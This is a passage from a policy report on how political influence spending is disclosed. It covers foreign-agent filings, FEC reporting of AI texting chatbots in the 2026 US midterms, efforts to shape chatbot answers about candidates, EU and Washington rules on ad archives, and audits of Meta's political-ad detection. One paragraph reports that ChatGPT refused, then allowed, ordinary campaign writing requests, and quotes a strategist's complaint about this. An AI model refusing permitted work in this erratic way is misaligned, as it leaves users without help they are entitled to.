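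The Act is so broad that an American charity might wonder whether it has to register after a foreign partner asks it to publicise a report, and wilful violations are crimes. Congress could justify such strict rules for foreign governments, whose interests may conflict with those of the United States. Applying them to everyone who pays a domestic firm to publish an opinion would be much harder to justify, and the opponents of the 2007 proposal would have a far stronger case against doing so.

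### Gaps in the foreign-agent law

Lobbyists for foreign companies can often avoid the more detailed filings required of foreign agents by registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, provided that no foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of their work. A foreign-owned technology company might therefore disclose much less than a foreign ministry about similar work.

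It is also unclear how far down the chain of payments the duty to register extends. The firm Bridges Partners disclosed that Israel was paying 14 to 18 social media influencers an estimated $7,000 per post. Cleveland-Stout, in *Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents*, reported that after five months of posts, campaigners wanted the influencers themselves to register. Cleveland-Stout works for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that is critical of US military involvement abroad and publishes Responsible Statecraft. The concern is still reasonable, because followers see the influencer and have probably never heard of the firm. The same question could arise for a company that supplies the AI for a texting campaign.

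Some filings contain little information. According to The Jerusalem Post, another contractor, Piro, listed its audience as the "General Public" and its websites as still to be determined, then added a $100,000 order in July for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative". Others contain so much that the important details are hard to find. Clock Tower X filed informational material 16 times in July 2026, and ten times on a single day in June. Reporters and researchers had to read such filings to connect the brands, and most foreign agents attract less attention.

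A disclaimer can make a site look more trustworthy. 404 Media described an AI-written think tank site made for Israel and aimed at AI search tools. Its articles had no named author. According to the site, accountability was "not anonymous" because a notice on every page named the registered agent. That is true, but readers who see a research institute's name at the top may reasonably expect researchers to be behind it.

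Enforcement depends heavily on the government's priorities. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Justice Department can still sue to make someone register, but an agent who only publishes propaganda is now less likely to be prosecuted for failing to do so.

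A sponsor that registers honestly also looks worse than one that hides its spending. A Quincy Institute researcher quoted by Ynet said Israel was on course to spend more than any other country on influence efforts known to the US government. That comparison covers only known efforts, so a government that paid for the same texts and websites through unregistered front companies would not appear in it.

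## Campaign spending reports in the 2026 US midterms

Candidates for Congress must report nearly all the money they spend, whether or not it goes on persuasion, with no exemption for advice and no 20% test. In 2026 dozens of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, and their reports should have covered this spending better than labour or lobbying forms would. The reports included some of it, but usually in entries too vague for a reader to recognise it.

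### Payees, amounts and purposes

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects and publishes the reports. According to the FEC's *Operating expenditures*, a candidate's committee must list any payee it has paid more than $200 in an election cycle. The entry gives the payee's name and address and the date, amount and purpose of the payment. For party committees and political action committees (PACs), which raise money to support or oppose candidates, the $200 threshold applies to a calendar year instead.

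The stated purpose of a payment can be very short. Under the FEC's *Purposes of disbursement*, an outsider should be able to tell easily from the payee's name and the stated purpose why the committee paid. "Outreach" and "Outside Services" don't meet that standard. An older FEC list gives "Subscription" and "Software/software licensing" as acceptable purposes, so a campaign that pays for ChatGPT can probably write only "OpenAI, subscription".

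Independent spending has faster deadlines. It covers messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate and are made without any candidate's involvement. Anyone who spends at least $1,000 on such messages in the last 20 days before an election must report it within 24 hours. Before then, the threshold is $10,000 and the deadline is 48 hours.

Candidates' last full report before the election on November 3, 2026 covered spending up to October 14, and their next was due on December 3. A candidate who launched a chatbot in late October could therefore wait until a month after the vote to report its cost. A super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, would have had to report the same chatbot within a day if its messages counted as independent spending.

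### The consultant's suppliers

The foreign-agent filings named SparkFire, the AI texting company that Israel's contractor had paid. If a candidate's consultant hired SparkFire, the campaign would normally report only its payment to the consultant.

This gap dates from 1983, when Walter Mondale's presidential campaign asked the FEC how to report its payments to consultants. The FEC replied that its regulations did not address subcontractors or the final recipients of the money. In comments to the FEC, the James Madison Center (2021), a legal group that opposes many campaign finance rules, says that a committee need not report what a vendor pays its own suppliers under a contract for services. The group adds that people have argued for limits on this exception, such as a requirement that the campaign and vendor deal at arm's length.

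*FEC should close campaign expenditure transparency loopholes*, by the watchdog group CREW, counts more than 570 campaigns that sent over half of their 2020 spending to a single vendor. Their reports showed little about where most of the money went, though the campaigns were not necessarily hiding anything, since one firm often buys all of a campaign's airtime.

The FEC does require campaigns to disclose who was ultimately paid through some other intermediaries. Under its *Reporting Ultimate Payees of Political Committee Disbursements*, a campaign that reimburses a staff member or pays a credit card bill must also name the business that supplied the goods if the sum is large enough. A campaign must therefore report a $300 AI subscription charged to a field director's card, but may not have to report a $300,000 AI texting contract signed by a consultant.

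### What 39 OpenAI subscriptions reveal

In September 2026 The Washington Post reported that 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle. Around 30 PACs and parties had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee had spent the most, roughly $9,700. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the Post article at length.

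OpenAI's policies prohibit candidates from using its tools to generate advertisements, yet two candidates wrote in their filings that they had used their OpenAI subscriptions for advertising. Another disclosed using AI to draft and personalise political messages or to make synthetic media, without naming the software. The filings gave reporters evidence that campaigns were breaking OpenAI's rules. Unfortunately, they also exposed the most candid filers, because a candidate who did the same thing but wrote only "subscription" would have satisfied the FEC without revealing that use.

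The true number of users is probably far higher than 39. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month in the United States since 2023. A candidate who subscribed from February to November would pay $200, which does not exceed the threshold, so the campaign's report need not name OpenAI. Campaigns can also use free versions, or AI features in software they already buy. One campaign finance report filed in Virginia lists $708.20 to Google for "Software Subscription" and $25,000 to the firm Middle Seat for "Digital Advertising" (Virginia Department of Elections, *Schedule D*, 2026). Either payment might have involved AI, but the entries do not show whether it did.

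Even if only two candidates ran for each of the 470 seats in Congress up for election in 2026, 39 candidates would be about 4% of the total. By contrast, Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) cites a summer survey in which 87% of campaigns and strategists said they used AI in their work. The survey covered a different group of people and many kinds of use, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

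A subscription is also weak evidence that AI persuaded anyone. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that the Post cites, 57% of consultants used AI every day, up from 34% a year earlier, but mainly for internal tasks. The amount paid doesn't show how a committee used AI either. The Republican committee's $9,700 would buy ChatGPT Plus for 40 people for a year or, at the generation cost of 7.4 cents per conversation worked out earlier, about 131,000 conversations with voters.

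OpenAI enforced its limits inconsistently. In the summer, the Post asked ChatGPT for texts aimed at mothers to raise funds for a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. By September it refused the same request. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate and later that day declined to write it again. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, complained that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a childcare policy but not to write a post promoting it. Anthropic loosened its own rules in September 2025, dropping a broad ban on campaign material but keeping its ban on targeting voters. These policies don't apply to a campaign that runs a freely available model on its own computers.

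### Canvassing by text

Convos, a start-up, sells campaigns a chatbot that texts with voters. A campaign supplies the candidate's biography, positions and events, and the chatbot sends a short opening text and answers whoever replies, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Convos's chief executive told NPR that the company worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026 (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms*, 2026).

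Its best-known job was for Defend Our Courts, a group that wanted to elect the liberal judge Chris Taylor to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in April 2026. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded, a rate of about 1% (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but the chatbot can't have contributed much. At the optimistic rate used earlier, one lasting supporter for every 20 conversations, 10,000 conversations would add about 500 votes.

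Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1%. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both claims could be true if most replies are too short to count as conversations or if each person received several texts.

If each opening text cost 3 cents, the Wisconsin campaign would have spent $33,000 on reaching people and about $740 on generating the conversations, or roughly $3.40 per conversation in total. That is close to what Chen and colleagues paid when they recruited people through Meta. If the campaign reported the total, an experienced reader could work out roughly how many texts it sent, but not how many people talked to the chatbot or what the chatbot told them.

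The Wisconsin race was a state election, so federal rules did not apply, but candidates for Congress used the same method. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican district in West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but adopted a texting chatbot so that more voters would feel heard. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what each voter cares about, and some try to change voters' minds. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative said that AI agents would soon phone voters to persuade them.

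Vendors told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters will react. But if a campaign pays a vendor directly, its spending report makes the payment public, and anyone who knows which names to look for can find it by searching the FEC's records by payee. Convos launched as PubSent, so a search for its current name could miss the earliest payments.

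### Messages with no placement cost

For most purposes, federal rules treat an online message as a "public communication" only if someone paid to place it on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. This test determines which of an outside group's online messages need a disclaimer, and it helps determine when a message planned with a candidate counts as a contribution. A candidate's campaign must report its spending on online messages even if it paid nothing for placement. For example, a campaign that pays a firm $5,000 to build a chatbot for its own website must list the $5,000.

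The law is less settled for outside groups. In 2014 the FEC's members split evenly over a group that had posted two anti-Obama videos on YouTube without paying for placement, and hadn't labelled the videos or reported their cost. A group can also argue that its message didn't urge anyone to vote for or against a candidate. The Wisconsin chatbot's opening text offered to answer questions about Taylor's "record and why it matters". If a nonprofit sent a similar text in a federal race, it could claim to be offering information. Its chatbot's later replies might urge a vote for or against a candidate in some conversations but not in others, and the group might not know which. A separate rule covers advertisements that merely name a candidate shortly before an election, but only on broadcast, cable and satellite.

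Campaigns usually resolve such doubts by asking the FEC for an advisory opinion, which requires the votes of four of its six members. The Commission lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, and by that October it had only two members. Without a quorum, the staff continue to publish reports, but the Commission cannot issue opinions, write rules or impose penalties. During those months, a group planning a chatbot for the midterms could not get an official answer about what it had to report.

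### Changing what chatbots say about candidates

About a quarter of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to the head of the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic group. Campaigns have started paying to influence the answers. In October 2026 a Reuters report, reprinted in The Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, described a presentation that the Texas firm Visigent had prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The plan was to publish hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, produce material for YouTube and Reddit, and buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite. The firm would then track the chatbots' answers and revise the material until the answers matched Minogue's platform.

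Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and nothing in the article shows that it bought the plan. Fees for such work range from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for consulting and paid placements.

Some of this work is plainly useful to voters. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots did not recognise the office as real. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online election reference, so that the race would be listed. Jordan Haines works for Run for Something, a liberal group that recruits candidates and built the software the candidate used. Haines believes candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has an interest in that being true, and it needs the same kind of test as the claim about Israel's websites.

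In a federal report, this spending would be scattered across ordinary entries:

| What the campaign buys | Likely entry in its report | Placement cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chatbots' answers | Software or subscription | No |
| Policy pages on its own website | Website or digital consulting | No |
| Articles on sites that chatbots cite | Digital advertising, or part of a consultant's fee | Yes |
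| A Ballotpedia profile the candidate writes | None if it costs nothing | No |

Only the paid articles would clearly need a disclaimer. A reader of the report could not tell whether "digital consulting" meant repairing a website or trying to get ChatGPT to recommend the candidate. Under the FEC's test, a stated purpose only has to make clear why the committee paid, and the name of a consulting firm usually makes that clear enough.

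### Labels in the states and in California

Most new laws on AI in campaigns concern labels rather than spending. By September 2026, more than 30 states had limited deceptive AI content in campaigns by banning it or requiring a disclaimer. In Texas's Republican Senate primary, Ken Paxton's campaign ran a fake video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, with small print saying that AI had made it. Deseret News (2026) reports that Cornyn's AI video attacking Paxton had no such notice. Both campaigns still had to report their spending.

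Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, noted that many of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI. The $80 million averages about $470,000 per advertisement. Sponsors pay to show an advertisement whether actors or software made it, so the total measures how widely the advertisements ran, not how much campaigns spent on AI.

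NPR reports that North Dakota and California also require campaigns to tell people in the first text message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Convos encourages its clients to do this everywhere. Its co-founder says some people talk for longer when they know, though he offers only anecdotes. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company that competes with these chatbots, told NPR that using AI to talk to voters is unethical, though a disclaimer makes it "a lot better".

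California has rules of both kinds. A 2024 state law requires campaign committees to label advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered. Adam Silver, who chairs the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, told Greenwood (2026), in *Q&A*, that the commission had consulted campaign consultants and lawyers and found a "middle ground" that would be easy to apply. But Silver also said that such rules affect speech, citing research by the consultants' association that found an AI disclaimer changes how some voters interpret a message.

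A 2023 state law requires influencers to disclose in the post when a committee has paid them to post about a candidate or ballot measure. Under a commission rule dating from 2013, committees must also generally report whom they pay for content on other people's websites and where it first appeared. That rule seems to fit the Visigent plan well. If a California campaign paid someone to praise its candidate on Reddit in the hope that chatbots would repeat it, its report would identify the post, which is much more useful to a reader than an entry for "digital consulting".

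### Undisclosed donors and the DISCLOSE Act

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter disclosure, reports in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors. In a New York House primary, groups linked to the two companies spent more than $15 million for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who favours AI regulation, according to filings cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Most of what is known about this spending concerns ordinary advertising and mailings rather than chatbots.

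The filings can be fairly detailed. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $338,000 that a super PAC spent to support one congressman, including $250,000 for digital advertising and $80,000 for text messages. The tracker does not record whether AI wrote the texts or answered the replies. It also lists a nonprofit that supported state legislators through issue advertisements, but found no disclosed amounts for them.

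A super PAC must name its donors, but those donors can include nonprofits that do not name their own. The U.S. Senate's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced with 46 co-sponsors, none of them Republican, is mainly meant to close this gap. Companies, unions, super PACs and most politically active nonprofits would have to file a report within 24 hours of spending more than $10,000 on campaign-related messages in a two-year cycle. Reports would have to list each payee who received more than $1,000 and each donor who gave $10,000 or more. The bill also covers many transfers between groups, so that donors could not hide their identities by giving through a chain of nonprofits.

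The bill would cover online messages that a group has "produced for a fee", as well as those it has paid to place. It would also cover messages that promote or attack a candidate without urging a vote. A nonprofit that hired Convos for a federal race would then find it much harder to argue that its chatbot was only answering questions.

The bill would leave several gaps. It requires a group to name the person it paid but not that person's suppliers, so a group could still hire an AI company through a consultant without naming the company. A group whose own staff built the chatbot might argue that nobody had produced it for a fee. If the group already had an audience, $10,000 would still pay for about 135,000 conversations.

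Critics of donor disclosure reasonably complain that the bill's safeguards are too narrow. Donors could keep their names private only with specific evidence that disclosure would expose them to serious threats, harassment or reprisals, and the bill excludes "social ostracism, negative commentary, or criticism" from those terms. Someone who feared losing customers over a gift to an unpopular cause might not qualify. Supporters can answer that the $10,000 minimum leaves out nearly all ordinary donors, and that donors who want to support a group's other work can prohibit the group in writing from spending their gifts on campaigns. Like the PRO Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

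### Small campaigns

Reporting rules could be most burdensome for the candidates who gain most from AI. A campaign that can't afford a speechwriter or a phone bank can now use AI to produce drafts and answer voters at any hour for very little money. Deseret News raises the possibility that AI will help candidates with small budgets reach more people, and Parsi's campaign is a plausible example. But record-keeping costs about the same however much a campaign spends. If a new AI report took five hours a quarter at $40 an hour, it would cost $800 a year, over three times the price of ChatGPT Plus. That would be negligible for a Senate campaign, but a first-time candidate with a volunteer treasurer might give up the chatbot to avoid the reporting.

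This is a good argument against asking every campaign to log each use of AI, which would include thousands of routine emails. It is a weaker argument against requiring a count of AI conversations with voters. Candidates already itemise their payments, and a texting vendor's software presumably counts conversations automatically, so adding the count to an existing entry would take minutes. The DISCLOSE Act would add nothing to a candidate's paperwork, because it does not cover candidates' own committees.

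The advantage to small campaigns may also be smaller than it looks, because AI does little to lower the cost of reaching voters. A million texts at 3 cents each would cost $30,000, which a well-funded opponent can afford much more easily.

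## Public archives of political advertisements

An ad archive can show which advertisements a campaign bought under an entry for "digital advertising" in its spending report, because the platform that sold the space supplies the data. Facebook opened its archive in 2018, and researchers have checked it much more thoroughly than anyone checks lobbying reports. The archive works fairly well for advertisers who identify themselves as political but badly for those who don't. When the European Union wrote stricter rules for political advertisements, Meta and Google stopped selling them there.

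### How an archive works

Facebook relies mainly on advertisers to declare their own political advertisements, according to *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* by Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy. An advertiser first confirms its identity and location, then writes a disclaimer naming whoever paid. It then ticks a box for each advertisement about elections, politics or social issues. Facebook shows the disclaimer with the advertisement and keeps both in its Ad Library for seven years.

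Facebook's software also looks for political advertisements that nobody declared. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, describe what can happen to them:

- If Facebook catches the advertisement before it runs, it never appears and never enters the archive.
- If Facebook catches it later, the company stops showing it and archives it with a notice that it ran without a disclaimer. The archive then never shows who paid.
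- If Facebook never catches it, it disappears from the library when it stops running.

For each political advertisement, the library shows the message, the dates it ran, and the age, gender and location of the people who saw it. It gives the spending on each one only as a range, such as $0 to $100, but a separate report gives the exact total for any page (an advertiser's Facebook account) that has spent more than $100.

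An archive is also much faster than most sponsors' own reports. Meta, Facebook's parent company, adds an advertisement to its advertisement library within 24 hours of its first appearance, however little it cost, so voters can look it up before they vote. But the library covers only the cost of placing the advertisement on Meta's services. It leaves out what the sponsor paid consultants or an AI company to produce it, and any spending elsewhere.

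Public advertisement archives and parties' spending reports are most useful together. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, WatchDog.MD's *Analysis of advertising spending by electoral competitors in the campaign* (2025) found about €237,000 of spending on 2,903 advertisements in Meta's library. Anyone could compare that figure with the parties' reports to the election commission. Nobody could do the same for Google, because its archive did not show how much political accounts had spent.

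Archives also let researchers study who sees political advertisements, which sponsors seldom have to report. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026), for example, draws on more than 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European elections.

### The first audits

Edelson and colleagues collected nearly 3.7 million advertisements from the US library, covering May 2018 to June 2019. Sponsors had spent about $625 million on them. Almost 10% of the advertisements (357,099), costing at least $37 million, had no disclaimer because their sponsors had not declared them and Facebook caught them only after they had started running. More than half of the pages in the library never named a payer. The researchers attributed this to confusion among advertisers and weak enforcement by Facebook, not just deliberate hiding.

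Some advertisements also went missing from the archive. After the researchers contacted Facebook, it restored 46,210 that it had removed by mistake, worth at least $7.4 million. Despite these faults, the researchers were able to use the archive to find 16 clusters of advertisers that appeared to be working together without disclosing it. They did this by grouping advertisements with similar wording. The clusters had spent more than $4 million.

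On December 10, 2019, two days before the UK general election, about 74,000 political advertisements disappeared from Facebook's ad library. BuzzFeed News reported that this was 40% of the UK total. Facebook blamed a bug and said that its teams had worked around the clock and kept the public informed. Edelson disputed that it had kept the public informed. A platform that keeps its own archive can lose the record just before an election. Form LM-10 reports are on the Department of Labor's website, where the employers who file them can't remove them.

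### How researchers found the advertisements Facebook missed

The first audit used only advertisements already in Facebook's political archive, so it could not show how many political advertisements Facebook had failed to recognise. Le Pochat and colleagues solved part of this problem. From July 2020 to February 2021, they tracked every page that Facebook had recently listed as a political advertiser in any of 71 countries. Each day they copied all the advertisements those pages were running, political or not, before they could disappear. After 14 days, they checked whether Facebook had identified each one as political. They collected 33.8 million advertisements from 215,030 pages.

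Because 33.8 million advertisements were too many to judge individually, the researchers relied on Facebook's rule that anything a politician or party advertises counts as political. They identified about 103,000 clearly political pages, using official lists of candidates and committees, other curated lists, and the categories the pages had chosen. They counted an advertisement as missed if one of these pages ran it without declaring it as political and Facebook did not catch it, and they found 116,963 such advertisements.

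Facebook caught 72,678 undeclared advertisements across all pages within 14 days, so it missed 61% more than it caught. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 300 of the caught advertisements from the United States. They judged 55% not to be political and 22% to be political, and could not agree on the rest. Facebook's mistakes included advertisements for ordinary products and health messages about COVID-19. If the same error rate applied worldwide, Facebook correctly caught at most about 32,500 political advertisements, even if every disputed one is counted as political, and missed more than three times as many.

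These results are worse than the archive's overall record, because most political advertisers declared their advertisements properly. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* reports that Facebook made the wrong decision in 83% of cases, but this figure excludes the millions of ordinary advertisements that Facebook correctly left alone. Among clearly political pages, Facebook missed 4.5% of political advertisements worldwide and about 1% in the United States, but as many as 45% in Malaysia. The missed advertisements cost an estimated $4.6 million to $9.2 million, less than 1% of the political spending in the study.

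The true number of missed advertisements is probably higher. Le Pochat and colleagues tracked only pages with at least one known political advertisement, so they could not see sponsors that had stayed out of the archive altogether. They also could not count misses by pages without an obvious political identity, such as charities, companies or a group like the invented Friends for Peace. They cite Sosnovik and Goga, who found that 4% of strongly political advertisements were undeclared, compared with 26% of marginally political ones. Readers probably need the archive most for sponsors whose politics are less obvious, since they already know that a candidate's page is political.

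Advertisers seldom stopped after being caught. The 75 pages with the most caught advertisements all kept advertising. When Facebook temporarily banned political advertisements after the 2020 US election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political advertisements ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

These archives were largely voluntary, though Canada's election law already required platforms to keep a registry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets common rules for all member states, and most of it has applied since October 10, 2025. It defines political advertising as preparing, placing or spreading a message "by any means" in either of two situations:

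- A political actor, such as a party or candidate, is behind the message, and it is not purely private or commercial.
- The message is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or the making of a law or regulation.

The definition is broad enough to include a gas company's paid campaign against a heating regulation, which US lobbying law would not cover. It excludes personal opinions and ordinary journalism. It also excludes privately organised ballots, so a union vote at a hospital would probably not count.

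The publisher has to label each political advertisement with the sponsor's name and provide a transparency notice, which is in effect a spending report attached to a disclaimer. Among other things, the notice must state:

- who the sponsor is, who controls it, and who paid if that was somebody else
- how much money and other benefits the providers of the service received, and how the publisher calculated the total
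- whether the money came from public or private sources, and from inside or outside the EU
- whether the sponsor or publisher used personal data to target the advertisement
- how many views and responses it received, where this is feasible.

Consultants, agencies and other firms in the chain must record what they invoiced and pass this to the publisher. This would close much of the gap in disclosure that arises in US campaigns when a consultant hires other companies. If a consultant paid an AI firm to help write an advertisement, the fee would normally count towards the published total, but the notice would not have to list it separately. The rule excludes suppliers of "purely ancillary" services, such as printing and computer services, if they have no direct influence on the advertisement's content.

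The regulation's definition includes work by a sponsor's own staff ("in-house activities"), but the preamble limits this to the chapter on targeting people with personal data. A party whose employees make and distribute its messages therefore does not have to publish a notice. US labour law has a similar exemption for regular employees.

The regulation also requires a single European repository, run by the Commission or a body it appoints, where anyone can search online political advertisements and their notices. The largest platforms must keep their own archives and connect them to the repository. Other online publishers must upload each advertisement within 72 hours. Entries must stay available for seven years after the advertisement last ran. The Commission had until April 10, 2026 to adopt the technical rules. In a brief six days later, *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in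 Transition* (2026), the civil liberties group Liberties was still urging the Commission to build the repository quickly.

### Meta and Google leave the market

Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU on September 22, 2025, and Meta did so on October 6, according to *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025). EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation, quotes the reason given as "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". Who Targets Me reports in *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* that Meta objected mainly to the rules on targeting. The duty to publish spending may have mattered less, since Meta had already been publishing spending ranges for years.

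The companies' existing archives also became less useful. Liberties found that Meta had merged its political archive into its general ad library, which made the data harder to use and reduced what was available. Google closed its historical archive of political advertisements, and Hunyadi and colleagues found that it had moved some old ones into other categories, including finance and cars.

The withdrawal removed most political advertising in Hungary, which held a parliamentary election in April 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, government bodies, the ruling party Fidesz and their allies accounted for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on the Meta and Google advertisements that Hunyadi and colleagues tracked. Many of the largest advertisers then disappeared. The bans therefore reduced the government side's large spending advantage, but also damaged the public record.

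Some political advertising continued without being declared. The National Resistance Movement, which Hunyadi and colleagues describe as a proxy organised by the government, launched 76 advertisements for eight AI-generated videos between October 10 and early December 2025. Meta had removed 47 of them by December 4, but 18 of those had run for at least a week. The most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people, while one that the group did not advertise had 28,000.

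The group spent at least €64,300 on the 47 removed advertisements. The cost of the other 29 is not public, because Meta publishes spending only for advertisements it has classified as political. Liberties reports that by late March 2026 the group had launched 183 political advertisements and had spent an estimated minimum of about €200,000. Meta had removed most of these advertisements one at a time but had not stopped the group from advertising.

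Hungary had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the campaign. Sponsors who failed to declare their advertisements therefore risked having the platform remove the advertisements, but faced little risk of action by the state.

### Whether detection has improved

The most detailed recent audit covers Cyprus, which held a parliamentary election in May 2026. Researchers at MEDDMO, a Mediterranean branch of EDMO, searched the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of parties and 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements on Meta's services and 887 on TikTok, which has banned such advertising since 2019. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that candidates' official accounts bought many of the advertisements on Meta's services. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations.

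MEDDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* documents five anonymous operations that placed more than 450 political advertisements.

SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* describes an analysis of 181 advertisements that 14 Fidesz candidates in Hungary placed in January 2026. Meta removed only 19 of them as political.

| Undeclared political advertisements | Number | Share caught by Meta |
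|---|---|---|
| Clearly political pages worldwide, 2020–21 (Le Pochat and colleagues) | 122,973 | 4.9% within 14 days |
| One Hungarian group, October to December 2025 (Hunyadi and colleagues) | 76 | 62%, many after a week or more |
| Fidesz candidates, January 2026 (SEE Check) | 181 | 10% |
| Cyprus election, 2026 (Carolan) | at least 2,457 | under 1% while still running |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The earlier audit covered many countries where Facebook allowed political advertising, while the recent ones cover two small markets where the company had banned it. A ban also gives sponsors more reason not to declare their advertisements. Still, the results show little sign of improvement in the EU, especially since a candidate's official page should be among the easiest cases to recognise. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025)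 cites another EU estimate, that Meta failed to detect 92.3% of undeclared political advertisements. These findings do not show how well Meta now performs in the United States.

Google did better in Cyprus, where the researchers found only one advertiser breaking its ban, with 15 advertisements. They credit Google's checks on each advertiser's identity, which is plausible. However, Liberties reports that Google removes advertisements that break its rules from its public archive, so the researchers may have missed some.

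The platforms removed many more advertisements after researchers pointed them out. On Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours of a meeting with the MEDDMO team. TikTok removed 631 advertisements within five days of its own meeting. The project took two people about a month each, so a regulator could probably run a similar check for every national election.

### An archive of every advertisement

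Platforms could avoid having to recognise political advertisements by archiving every advertisement. Le Pochat and Edelson argued for this in an article published by CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act already comes close to this. It requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable repository of every advertisement they show, including commercial ones, until a year after it last ran. Researchers should therefore be able to find political advertisements that were not declared as political. The platform must name the advertiser and the payer and give the number of people reached, but the Act does not require it to disclose the price. Sponsors could therefore still keep their spending private by failing to declare an advertisement as political.

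In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned its ad repository. The Commission found that X made the repository slow to search and left out important information such as the content of an advertisement and who had paid for it. The fine shows that the EU is willing to enforce the duty, but it may not have solved the problem, since the MEDDMO researchers could not get the data they needed from X for the Cyprus election five months later.

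### Washington State's case against Meta

Washington State requires companies that sell political advertising to let anyone inspect their records, and it extended this rule to digital platforms in 2018. The Washington Supreme Court case *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) began with 12 requests from three people. Meta did not deny that its answers broke the law. Its Ad Library held much of the required information, but not the sponsor's street address, the exact cost, the date and method of payment, the audience the sponsor targeted or the exact number of views.

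The trial court imposed the maximum penalty of $10,000 for each of 822 violations and tripled the total to $24.66 million because it found that Meta had acted intentionally. Legal costs brought the bill to about $35.2 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) describes the penalty as probably the largest ever for a campaign finance violation in the United States.

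In June 2026, six of the nine justices upheld Meta's liability. The other three wanted a trial to establish how heavy the burden on the company was. No majority agreed on the penalty, so the lower court's figure stood.

Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) gives the company's reasons for taking the case to the US Supreme Court. Meta argues that the law burdens platforms rather than speakers, and that candidates already have to report much of the same information. It calls the two-day deadline for answering requests unworkable. It also says the law led Meta, Google and Yahoo to ban political advertising in the state, which hurts new candidates who can't afford television. A federal appeals court accepted similar arguments against a Maryland law in 2019.

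The argument about small candidates is serious, because online advertising is cheap and the EU's experience shows that platforms do stop selling political advertisements. Justice Whitener replied in the lead opinion that the law might affect Meta's motivation to carry political speech but did not prevent it, according to MediaPost's *Washington Court Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Political Ads*. That answers the claim that the state has forbidden political speech, but it does not help a candidate who can no longer buy an advertisement.

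Meta's complaint about the deadline is weaker, because the law lets a platform publish the records online instead of answering each request. Meta could have added the missing details to its Ad Library. It would still have had to identify which advertisements were political, which the audits suggest is harder. Political advertisements kept appearing on its services in Washington after it banned them, as they later did in Europe.

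Washington's rules also require a platform to disclose any AI that it provided to make "synthetic media" for a political advertisement. This would cover a video that a campaign made with Meta's tools, but not one that it made with other software and uploaded.

### Whether a partisan chatbot is an advertisement

An archive stores fixed messages, such as videos or captioned pictures, but a chatbot writes something different for each person. The chatbot that supported Chris Taylor in Wisconsin sent an opening text to 1.1 million people, which an archive could easily have stored. If the 10,000 conversations that followed had been as long as those in the earlier worked example, the chatbot's side alone would have been about 18 million words. Publishing the conversations in full would also expose what voters had said about their politics.

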